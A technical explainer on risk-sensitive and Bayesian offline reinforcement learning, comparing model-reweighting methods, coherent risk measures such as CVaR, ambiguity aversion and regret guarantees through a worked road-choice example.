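This derivation connects Guo and colleagues' policy updates to expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm. The imaginary observation favours optimism, and they introduce the pessimism themselves, so the derivation doesn't show that rewards are evidence for pessimistic dynamics.

PhyB gives a candidate more weight when it gives a low next value, whereas Bayes' rule gives it more weight when it made the recorded transitions more probable. Under PhyB, two agents with the same dataset but different goals would therefore end up with different weights. Lin and colleagues argue that the weights follow standard Bayesian principles because they depend on Q-values, which depend on the dataset, but this is not the kind of dependence Bayes' rule requires.

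In the PSPO paper, Lin and colleagues call their weights a *generalised* posterior, a statistical term for a prior updated with a loss function in place of a likelihood, and distinguish it from a posterior based on observed transitions. The state-action pairs only determine where PSPO compares the candidate models with the critic, and the recorded next states don't affect the score. The label is accurate, but whether agreement with the critic is a good reason to trust a model depends on how good the critic is, and the critic learns partly from the models.

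PMDB's and PhyB's weights probably make the most sense as part of the agent's decision rule. They determine how much each candidate counts when the agent evaluates an action, which can be a sensible precaution even if the weights are wrong as probabilities. An agent that needs to forecast whether a journey will succeed should use the original belief, which gives the new road a 67% chance. Taking the lower of two draws gives 53%, which is too low if the original belief is well calibrated.

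An agent that keeps learning should store and update the original belief, and reweight a fresh copy each time it has to choose. After a failure on the new road, Bayes' rule raises the weight of $p=0.2$ to 0.48 if applied to the original belief and to 0.61 if applied to the reweighted one. Reweighting that second updated belief before the next decision would apply the same caution twice.

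## Reweighted beliefs as attitudes to risk

To value uncertain gains and losses, researchers in finance developed a theory of weightings that, like those of PMDB and PhyB, express caution rather than knowledge. In this theory, the belief average and the worst case are two ends of one scale. The theory also provides a test that some reweighting rules fail.

### Between the average and the worst case

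The best-known measure on this scale is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level $\alpha$, it is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the belief. If $q(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of a policy's return across the candidates, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

On the new road, the worst half of the belief consists of $p=0.2$, with weight 0.2, and $p=0.6$, with weight 0.3. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become 0.4 and 0.6, and $p=0.9$ gets no weight, so the road's value is $0.4\times20+0.6\times60=44$. The value is 20 under the worst fifth of the belief and 67 under the whole belief. An agent prefers the canal road to the new road if $\alpha$ is below about 0.66.

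An adversary that reweights the belief produces the same numbers. It can choose any weights that sum to 1, but it can't multiply a candidate's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, it doubles the weight on the candidate $p=0.2$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and puts the remaining 0.6 on $p=0.6$. At $\alpha=1$, it can't change the belief. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it can move all the weight to the worst candidate.

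The same duality holds for a whole class of measures. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions, which for returns are:

1. If one return is at least as high as another under every candidate, its value is at least as high.
2. Adding a constant to a return adds the same constant to its value.
3. Multiplying a return by a positive number multiplies its value by that number.
4. The value of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their values.

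Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, give the standard result that a measure is coherent exactly when it is the lowest expectation over a suitable set $\mathcal B$ of reweighted beliefs:

$$\rho(\pi)=\min_{b'\in\mathcal B}\;\sum_T b'(T)\,J(\pi,T)$$

An agent with a coherent risk measure is therefore a worst-case planner whose adversary chooses a belief from $\mathcal B$ instead of a single set of dynamics. The agent averages over the candidate dynamics if $\mathcal B$ contains only the original belief, and plans for the worst candidate if $\mathcal B$ contains every reweighting.

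Instead of limiting the adversary, the entropic risk measure charges it for changing the belief, much as the derivation of the variance penalty charged it for changing next-state probabilities:

$$-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_T b(T)\,e^{-\beta J(\pi,T)}=\min_{b'}\Big[\sum_T b'(T)J(\pi,T)+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(b'\,\|\,b)\Big]$$

At $\beta=0.02$, the adversary's best choice of weights on the new road is about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27. The average under those weights is 50.6, and adding the penalty of 8.4 for changing the weights gives the road a value of about 59. This measure also approaches the average as $\beta$ approaches 0 and the worst case as $\beta$ grows.

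But it isn't coherent, because it fails the third condition. If all rewards double, the new road's value rises only from 59 to about 102, while the canal road's doubles to 110, so the agent switches roads. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related measure that is coherent, the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which limits the KL divergence to $-\ln\alpha$ instead of penalizing it. At $\alpha=0.5$, the new road's EVaR is about 34, below its CVaR of 44, because every reweighting that CVaR allows also satisfies EVaR's limit.

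### Which reweightings are coherent

Taking the lowest of two draws gives each part of the belief a weight that depends only on its rank. To see when such a rule is coherent, we can split the belief about the new road into ten equally likely slices, two with $p=0.2$, three with $p=0.6$ and five with $p=0.9$. The rule assigns ten fixed weights in order, from the slice where a road does worst to the slice where it does best.

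If the weights never rise from worst to best, the largest weights fall on the lowest values. This produces the lowest average of any arrangement of the ten weights. The rule is therefore coherent, because it takes the minimum average over a set of reweighted beliefs, one for each arrangement.

Suppose some slice has a larger weight than a worse slice. Swapping the two weights would lower the road's value. The rule uses the swapped arrangement for another road on which the two slices come in the opposite order, so any set that reproduced the rule would have to contain both arrangements. But then the rule doesn't take the minimum over that set. So a rank-based rule is coherent exactly when a slice's weight never rises with its value, or, as *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* puts it, when the rule "assigns bigger weights to worse cases".

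The lowest of $N$ draws passes this test because its reweighting factor is proportional to $(1-F)^{N-1}$, which falls as the quantile $F$ rises. The $k$-th lowest draw fails when $k > 1$, because its factor rises from zero at the bottom of the belief.

This failure can make an agent avoid spreading its risk. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates. Road A is worth 0 under one candidate and 100 under the other 99. Road B is the same, but with a different bad candidate. If the agent divides its journeys equally between the roads, the average journey is worth 50 under either bad candidate and 100 under the other 98.

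| | Road A or road B alone | Half the journeys on each |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of ten draws | 90.4 | **90.9** |
| Second lowest of ten draws | **99.6** | 99.2 |

With the second-lowest rule, which Guo and colleagues used in their main experiments, the agent prefers to put all its journeys on one road. Optimising a single quantile has the same fault because it puts all the weight on that quantile and none on anything worse, as *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) notes. An agent may still want to discard the worst member of a badly trained ensemble, but that is a reason to doubt the belief, and correcting the belief first would be cleaner.

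Rank-based measures whose weights never rise with value are called spectral. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes how to write any of them as a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. For the lower of two draws, level $\alpha$ has density $2\alpha$ in the mixture, and on the new road

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\,d\alpha=53.1$$

which matches the value from drawing pairs of candidates. The mixture also responds to good outcomes that a single CVaR can miss. If the new road were worth 900 instead of 90 at $p=0.9$, its CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ would still be 44, but the lower-of-two value would rise to about 256.

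PhyB mixes several of the lowest draws, and Lin and colleagues derive the corresponding factor. If $a_i$ is the weight on the draw with $i$ draws below it, the factor is

$$\xi(F)=N\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}a_i\binom{N-1}{i}F^i(1-F)^{N-1-i}$$

and its derivative is

$$\xi'(F)=N(N-1)\sum_{i=0}^{N-2}(a_{i+1}-a_i)\binom{N-2}{i}F^i(1-F)^{N-2-i}$$

The mixture is coherent if the $a_i$ are fixed and never increase from the lowest draw to the highest, because then no term of the derivative is positive. An equal mix of the lowest $k$ draws is therefore coherent, although the $k$-th lowest draw on its own is not.

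PhyB's exponential weights also never rise with rank, but they depend on the values, so a higher value under one candidate can lower the value of the mix. This violates the first condition for coherence. Lin and colleagues describe a "spectral function" for PhyB in the limit of large $N$, but that function also depends on the values, so the theory of spectral measures doesn't apply.

### Once per episode or at every step

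In an episode with several steps, the agent can apply a risk measure once, to the total return, or at every step. These approaches are usually called static and dynamic risk, respectively.

In the earlier example where the agent must cross the new road twice to earn 100, trying both crossings is worth 4, 36 or 81 under the three candidates. Applying the lower-of-two rule once to these values gives $0.36\times4+0.39\times36+0.25\times81=35.7$. Applying it at each step gives every crossing a success probability of 0.531, so trying both is worth $0.531^2\times100=28.2$. The table compares these values with the earlier averages, for two crossings and for ten.

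| | Two crossings | Ten crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one model per episode | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Lower of two, once per episode | 35.7 | 9.0 |
| Average, model redrawn at each step | 44.9 | 1.8 |
| Lower of two, at each step | 28.2 | 0.2 |

Over ten crossings, applying the rule once cuts the average roughly in half, while applying it at every step cuts it to about a tenth. Caution compounds because the adversary gets a new budget at each step. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, an adversary that acts once can double the probability of a bad path, while one that acts at each of ten steps can multiply it by up to 1,024.

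Stepwise caution, like reward penalties, does not account for independent errors offsetting each other. If the stage errors in the earlier ten-stage journey are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, taking the lower of two draws for the whole journey reduces its value by about 18. Taking the lower of two draws at each stage reduces it by about 56.

Dynamic risk remains popular because static risk can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In state A, it can either accept 0 or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In state B, it receives 10.

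With CVaR at $\alpha=0.7$, the plan to gamble is worth about $-7$ before the start and the plan to accept 0 is worth about 3, so the agent plans to accept. If it then reaches the first place and applies the same measure to what remains, gambling is worth about 14, so it gambles. The choice changes because the worst 70% of outcomes includes half of the wins when measured from the first place, but only losses and payments of 10 when measured before the start.

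This reversal is called time inconsistency. A dynamic measure avoids it by evaluating what follows each state the same way at every stage, so a Bellman equation holds. With a static measure, the best action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

#### A recursion that fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed optimising static CVaR by dynamic programming, with the current risk level added to the state. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by $\xi$, the level there changes from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\xi$, which shows how much of the budget remains. The agent picks the best action for each combination of state and level. Many later algorithms adopted this recursion.

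Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the risk levels. Their counterexample is the problem with two starting places, at $\alpha=0.5$. The agent does best by accepting 0 at the first starting place, which gives a CVaR of 0. The recursion gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

The error arises because, in the recursion, the agent chooses its action at the first place after the adversary has decided how much weight to put there. The agent does better to gamble if that weight is above 0.6 and to accept if it is below. The adversary does best by setting the weight to exactly 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the second place contributes $0.4\times10=4$.

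A real agent must commit to a policy before the adversary chooses the weights. If it accepts, the adversary puts all the weight on the first place, and the value is 0. If it gambles, the adversary puts a weight of 0.4 there, and the value is $-14$. The recursion swaps the order of the agent's maximum and the adversary's minimum, which can raise the result.

The recursion is correct for a policy fixed in advance, and Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the mistake went unnoticed. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the recursion can overestimate the CVaR of a policy whose actions depend on the running risk level. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level needed. An older method, which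 adds the reward collected so far to the state, remains correct, but it has to handle an unbounded continuous quantity.

#### Soft-robust criteria

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR once per episode, and only to the uncertainty about the dynamics. Their soft-robust criterion mixes it with the average:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E_{T\sim b}[J(\pi,T)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,T)]$$

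With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the new road is worth $0.5\times67+0.5\times44=55.5$, slightly more than the canal road. In the dual form, the adversary can multiply each candidate's original weight by between 0.5 and 1.5. Good candidates therefore always keep some weight, whereas under CVaR alone the adversary can reduce it to zero.

Finding the best memoryless policy for this criterion is NP-hard because one policy has to work for several models at once. It remains NP-hard at $\lambda=0$, where the agent only averages over the models, so the risk measure isn't the source of the difficulty.

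An earlier soft-robust method, from *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018), is easier to optimise because it builds robustness into each step. According to Lobo and colleagues, without the robust part it reduces to planning in the predictive dynamics. On a small MDP, they measured how far a policy's true return fell short of its estimate under the stepwise and whole-episode methods. Only the stepwise method was too optimistic on average. They prove that the whole-episode method isn't too optimistic on average for $\lambda=0$, assuming that the belief is a correct posterior.

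The agent can also avoid searching over policies by choosing from a fixed list. *An offline risk-aware policy selection method for Bayesian Markov decision processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2026) uses other algorithms to generate the list, then selects the policy with the best risk-aware value over the posterior. The agent can estimate that value by evaluating each policy in sampled models, but it can't do better than the best policy on the list.

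### Unlucky outcomes and unknown dynamics

The CVaR of 44 for the new road accounts for uncertainty about $p$, but not for randomness in the outcome of a journey. On a single journey the agent receives either 0 or 100. Failures make up 33% of these outcomes, so the worst half consists of all the failures and some successes, and its average is $0.17\times100/0.5=34$.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total return in this way, for an agent that updates its belief as it acts. They prove that the adversary can act on both sources of uncertainty, multiplying a candidate's weight by one factor and the probability of a path under that candidate by another, as long as the product of the factors is at most $1/\alpha$. On the new road at $\alpha=0.5$, it could raise the weight of $p=0.2$ from 0.2 to 0.34 and the probability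 of failure under that candidate from 0.8 to 0.94. The factors are about 1.70 and 1.18, and their product is 2.

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm searches a tree in which the agent and the adversary take turns. In one test, an agent with 10 units of money could bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, with an unknown but probably high chance of winning. When set to optimise the worst 20% of outcomes, the algorithm averaged 20.1 in those outcomes and 46.8 overall. A planner that maximised the average reached 59.4 overall, but only 17.1 in the worst 20%.

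At the 3% level, their algorithm almost stopped betting and kept its 10 units. A cautious planner that replaced the unknown chance of winning with its average kept betting, and lost everything in the worst 3% of games. If every round had the average 1 in 11 chance of losing, the probability of six losses in a row would be about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the prior it is about 1.9%, because the chance of losing is unknown but the same in every round. Caution therefore helps an agent little if it calculates the probability of a bad outcome as though the model were redrawn at every step.

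Hau and colleagues point out that the 2021 paper extended the flawed CVaR recursion to the Bayesian setting without proof. The measured returns aren't affected, and neither is the result about the shared budget, because it concerns a fixed policy. But solving the game is no longer guaranteed to give the policy with the best CVaR.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* presents 1R2R, an offline method that uses dynamic risk instead. At each step of a rollout, 1R2R samples several next states from the ensemble, reweights them towards those with low values, and draws one, whereas PMDB reweights the models. Rigter and colleagues prefer to reweight at each step because it discourages the policy from leaving the region the data covers at any point, and because reweighting whole episodes would require long rollouts, in which model errors accumulate. They acknowledge that dynamic risk can be too conservative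 and is hard to interpret, and they evaluate the resulting policies by static CVaR.

1R2R doesn't distinguish a lack of data from randomness in the environment. If everything is normally distributed and the value is a linear function of the next state, its caution depends on $\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$, where $\sigma_E$ measures disagreement between models and $\sigma_A$ measures randomness. If the agent knows that $p$ is exactly 0.6, CVaR over outcomes at $\alpha=0.5$ values the new road at 20, while CVaR over models values it at 60.

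In a test of 1R2R, an agent had to exchange currency before a deadline while the rate moved randomly. Reweighting raised the average of the worst 10% of runs from 31.4 to 64.0, but lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8. With one model in place of the ensemble, the worst 10% still averaged 61.3, so most of the benefit in this task came from caution about the random exchange rate rather than about the dynamics.

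*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) separates the two kinds of caution. It applies an inner risk measure to the random outcomes under each candidate and an outer one to the belief over candidates. The table shows this for a single journey on the new road, using either the average or the worst half at each level.

| Inner: random outcomes | Outer: unknown dynamics | New road |
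|---|---|---|
| average | average | 67 |
| average | worst half | 44 |
| worst half | average | 46 |
| worst half | worst half | 12 |

For the last row, the worst half of outcomes averages 0, 20 and 80 under the three candidates. Averaging these over the worst half of the belief gives $0.4\times0+0.6\times20=12$, much lower than the 34 from applying CVaR once to all outcomes together.

Han and colleagues motivate the separation with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution. A single CVaR averages the bottom 5% of all the incomes the policymaker considers possible, pooled across distributions. A two-layer version takes the poorest 5% within each possible distribution, then focuses on the distributions under which that group does worst. Han and colleagues consider this fairer. It answers the policymaker's question more directly,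 but it also adds a second layer of caution, so the two results aren't comparable at the same level.

Their method applies both measures at every step. The Bellman backup is still a contraction if both measures are coherent, but the caution they add compounds over the episode.

Risk aversion over the posterior, the outer layer, matters less as data accumulate. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it lowers the estimated value on average, by an amount that grows with the aversion and shrinks with more data. After six successes in eight recorded journeys, the worst half of the posterior gives the new road an average value of about 59, which is 11 below the average over the whole posterior. After 60 successes in 80 journeys, the value is about 71, less than 4 below the average. Caution about random outcomes doesn't fade with more data. Even if the agent knew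 that $p$ was 0.75, the worst half of outcomes would average only 50.

### Ambiguity aversion

Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the odds themselves. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single belief fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely.

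Critics regard this pattern as a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that people can sometimes remove the ambiguity themselves. If an urn contains only red and black balls, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on guarantees an even chance of winning, as the coin flip between actions A and B did. The agent at the fork can't do this, because no road does well when the new road fails.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave a set of axioms that allow Ellsberg's pattern. One axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The agent that preferred one road to dividing its journeys between two violates this axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it had a set of beliefs and maximised its lowest expected utility over that set. This maxmin rule has the same form as the duality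 for coherent risk measures.

The theorem doesn't specify which beliefs belong in the set. A large set could reflect poor evidence or a strong dislike of ambiguity, and we can't tell which from the agent's choices alone.

Maxmin agents can also change their minds in ways they could have predicted. Suppose Ellsberg's bettor chooses "black or yellow" and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The bettor now has a bet on black but would rather have one on red, because the lowest possible chance of red is one third and the lowest possible chance of black is zero. A rectangular set of beliefs removes this reversal, but only by making the bettor prefer "red or yellow" from the start.

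Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a smooth alternative, in which the agent maximises

$$\sum_T b(T)\,\phi\big(J(\pi,T)\big)$$

for a concave function $\phi$. The belief $b$ describes what the agent knows, and the curvature of $\phi$ describes how much it dislikes ambiguity. With $\phi(x)=-e^{-\beta x}$, the agent ranks policies exactly as the entropic measure does, so at $\beta=0.02$ the new road is as good as a certain 59.

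One objection is that the agent needs weights for the candidates, but a situation was supposed to be ambiguous because it lacks such weights. Another is that the agent values roads with equal odds differently. If it trusts its weights, a single journey on the new road succeeds with probability 0.67, just as on a road where it knows that $p$ is 0.67. Yet it values the new road at 59 and the known road at 67.

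For a single journey, this difference is hard to justify. It makes more sense for an agent that commits to many journeys on the same road, because luck then averages out but a bad $p$ doesn't. But an agent that dislikes risk in its total return would already take this into account. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ over outcomes, the new road is worth 34 for one journey, and its value per journey approaches 44 as the number of journeys grows. The road with a known $p$ of 0.67 is also worth 34 for one journey, but its value per journey approaches 67.

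## What can be proved about the resulting policies

The proofs that PMDB converges and steadily improves concern the agent's own estimate of its return. Researchers judge a policy in the true environment by its suboptimality gap, which is the best policy's return there minus the chosen policy's return. The table shows the gap for each road.

| | Weight | New road | Canal road | Known road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
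| $p=0.2$ | 0.2 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| $p=0.6$ | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| $p=0.9$ | 0.5 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Average gap | | **7** | 19 | 24 |
| Largest gap | | 35 | 35 | 40 |

Some guarantees limit the Bayesian regret, which is the average gap over environments drawn from the agent's prior. Others hold for any fixed environment and nearly all the datasets it could produce. The new road does best on average, but an agent that takes it loses 35 if $p=0.2$, and no average-case guarantee rules out that loss.

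### Best on average, if the prior is right

The average gap of a policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{T\sim b}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',T)-J(\pi,T)\Big]=\mathbb E_{T\sim b}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',T)\Big]-\mathbb E_{T\sim b}\big[J(\pi,T)\big]$$

The first part is 74 at the fork whichever road the agent takes, so minimising the average gap is the same as maximising the average return. The Bayes-optimal policy does this by definition. Any upper bound on another method's average gap over the prior, even a pessimistic method's, therefore also applies to the Bayes-optimal policy.

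All of this assumes that environments are drawn from the agent's prior. Suppose the agent uses the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but the correct weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new road then averages 46 instead of 67, and the agent, which still takes it, averages 9 less than it would on the canal road. Moving a share $x$ of the weight from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.2$ lowers the new road's average by $70x$, so the agent loses nothing as long as $x$ is below about 0.17. In general, if the total variation distance between the agent's belief and the correct one is $D$, the agent loses at most $2D$ times the range of possible returns.

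A low average gap also gives some protection in a single environment. Gaps are never negative, so the average gap is at least $w$ times the gap in any environment with weight $w$. The gap in that environment is therefore at most the average gap divided by $w$. For the new road at $p=0.2$, this limit is $7/0.2=35$, which equals the true gap. For an environment with a weight of one in a million, the limit is a million times the average gap, which is practically no protection.

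### Regret while learning online

The best-known average-case results for an agent that keeps acting in the true environment are about posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling with one draw per episode.

Let $T$ be the true dynamics, $T_k$ the model drawn in episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ the best policy for $T_k$. Given the data so far, $T$ and $T_k$ have the same distribution, so the best return under one has the same average as the best return under the other. This gives

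$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',T)-J(\pi_k,T)\Big]=\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_k,T_k)-J(\pi_k,T)\big]$$

At the fork, the average best return is 74 and the sampler's average true return is 64.6, so its Bayesian regret on the first journey is 9.4. The right-hand side can be large only if the drawn model and the true environment differ at places that $\pi_k$ visits, and those visits give the agent the data to resolve the difference.

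Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) used this idea to bound total regret for any prior in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. Osband and Van Roy (2016) improved the bound in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*. The best later bound is in Goo and Hong (2026), *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. The table compares the bounds for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column gives the best rate any algorithm can guarantee in the same setting.

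| | Prior | Total regret | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband, Russo and Van Roy | any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy | independent Dirichlet for each state and action | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ |
| Goo and Hong | any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ |

The last two bounds have the same form, but Goo and Hong let the dynamics differ from one step of the episode to the next, so their agent has more to learn. Their result also covers priors in which the dynamics of different states are linked, as the two roads are in the running example.

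The link between a drawn model and its own values had made a sharp bound difficult. Standard results limit how far observed frequencies can stray from the truth when one uses them to average a fixed set of values. Here the values $V_k$ come from the drawn model, and so depend on the same data. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat T$ between the two models:

$$(T_k-T)V_k=(T_k-\hat T)V_k+(\hat T-T)V+(\hat T-T)(V_k-V)$$

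where $V$ contains the best values in the true environment and each product is an average over next states. The first two terms pair each model with its own values, and standard results apply. Only the last term needs a limit that holds for all possible values at once, which costs an extra factor of $\sqrt S$. Goo and Hong prove that the last term shrinks fast enough to keep this factor out of the leading part of the bound.

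The factor does appear in an additional term of order $S^2AH^2$, which can be larger than the leading term for many episodes. Suppose there are 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, with rewards of at most 1 per step. After a million episodes, the leading term is a million, or 1 unit of reward per episode out of a possible 10. The additional term is 10 million, which equals all the reward available in those episodes. The theorem also assumes exact draws from the posterior, which an ensemble doesn't provide.

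### Why lower confidence bounds can increase regret

An offline agent can't visit the places where its models disagree to find out which is right. Many offline methods respond by maximising a lower confidence bound, which is an action's average value under the belief minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation. Maximising the average value alone already minimises the average gap, so the penalty can only raise that gap or leave it unchanged. At the fork, a large enough $\beta$ makes the agent take the canal road, which raises its average gap from 7 to 19.

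*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a more cautious measure in problems with a single decision. It defines regret as the level that the gap does not exceed with probability $1-\delta$ under the belief. At $\delta=0.2$, this regret is 0 for the new road and 35 for the canal road. At $\delta=0.1$, it is 35 for both.

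In the main example, one arm of a slot machine is certain to be worth 0. Each of the other arms has an average value of $\beta\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, independently of the rest. Every arm then has a lower confidence bound of 0, and an agent that maximises this bound gives up any value the other arms have if it breaks the tie in favour of the certain arm. With ten arms, $\delta=0.1$ and the $\beta$ of an earlier published method (about 10.7), its regret is more than $12\sigma$. An agent that picks an arm with the highest average has a regret of at most about $4.3\sigma$.

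The example is somewhat contrived, because the arms' average values depend on the agent's own $\beta$, but the reason behind it is general. An action whose value is known for certain can't turn out worse or better than expected, so choosing it can mean missing a better action, which adds to regret. In their simulations with normally distributed beliefs, Petrik and colleagues found no value of $\beta$ at which the method using lower confidence bounds beat the plain average.

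They also propose BRMOB, an algorithm that directly minimises upper bounds on regret and may choose at random. At the fork with $\delta=0.1$, tossing a coin between the new road and the canal road reduces the regret from 35 to 17.5. This is an average over the toss, so the agent may still lose 35 on a single journey.

Regret isn't the only reasonable measure, and Petrik and colleagues agree that lower confidence bounds are suitable when the goal is a high quantile of the return.

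### From a belief to one true environment

A Bayes-optimal policy can also have a small gap in a fixed environment if its belief has become accurate. Fellows and colleagues prove this for SOReL, their offline method. They measure the belief's accuracy by its posterior information loss,

$$I^\pi=\mathbb E_{T'\sim b}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,T'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

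where $T$ is the true dynamics, and the inner average is over states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the true environment, with more weight on early ones. (If rewards are unknown, each distribution covers the reward as well.) With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\;\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{I^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big)}$$

No gap can exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the limit is informative only when it is below 100. This requires the largest $I^\pi$ to be below about 0.0029, which is demanding. If an event has a true probability of 0.75 and every candidate gives it 0.71, the divergence is already 0.004. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 requires an $I^\pi$ of about 0.000025.

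The supremum is over all policies, so the belief must be accurate everywhere any policy could reach. Ni and colleagues object that this effectively requires data on everything. They think one could prove the result for the Bayes-optimal policy alone.

Fellows and colleagues then show how fast the gap shrinks. For a model with $d$ parameters and $N$ recorded transitions, the average gap over datasets is of order

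$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)N}}$$

once $N$ is large enough. Halving the gap takes four times as much data, the best possible rate for models of this kind. The result holds for one fixed environment, so the agent no longer has to assume that environments are drawn from its prior.

Other assumptions replace that one. The model must depend smoothly on its parameters, the data must be able to identify the right values, and the posterior must narrow around them at the usual rate. Large neural networks usually violate the second condition, which Jain and Bates's proof about ensembles also requires. The formula also leaves out an unknown constant, and Fellows and colleagues themselves see little use for such rates in deciding whether a particular dataset is large enough.

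They use the posterior information loss for that purpose instead. For models that predict normal distributions, this loss adds the squared error of the average prediction to the disagreement between candidates, with both terms scaled by the predicted variance. An agent can estimate both terms from its dataset, but the estimate describes the states in the dataset, and the theorem requires the loss under the worst policy. An ensemble whose members agree but are wrong outside the data would still get a low estimate.

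### Coverage and the case for pessimism

Coverage describes how well the data represent what a particular policy would do. A common coefficient is

$$C_\infty(\pi)=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. If 2% of the recorded choices at the fork are for the new road, a policy that always takes it has a ratio of 50 there. If none are, its coefficient is infinite.

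Suppose the agent simply maximises an estimate $\hat J$ and ends up with the policy $\hat\pi$. Its gap relative to another policy $\pi$ is at most

$$\big[J(\pi,T)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi,T)\big]$$

The second bracket is the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of the policy it chose. The agent could choose any policy, so bounding this amount in advance requires good coverage of all policies.

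A pessimistic agent maximises a lower bound $L$ instead, such as the minimum over an uncertainty set that contains the truth. Then

$$J(\pi,T)-J(\hat\pi,T)\;\le\;J(\pi,T)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi,T)-L(\pi)$$

The first step holds because $L$ is a lower bound, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $L$. The result has no bracket for $\hat\pi$, so only the comparison policy needs good coverage.

In the earlier example, a hundred roads are each worth 50, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose there is also a well-recorded road worth 60, whose estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the hundred is about 75, so an agent that trusts its estimates takes that road and gets 50. If the agent instead subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate, that road's estimate drops to about 45 and the well-recorded road's to about 57, so the agent takes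 the well-recorded road and gets 60.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, made this case for a method that has no model of the dynamics and subtracts a penalty in each Bellman backup. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, made it for learned models. Their algorithm plans for the worst case over the models in a class $\mathcal M$ whose predictions on the data are close to those of the best-fitting one. (RAMBO solves an approximate version of this problem.)

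If $\mathcal M$ is finite and contains the true dynamics, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen policy satisfies, for every policy $\pi$ at once,

$$J(\pi,T)-J(\hat\pi,T)\;\le\;\frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(c_2\lvert\mathcal M\rvert/\delta)}{n}}$$

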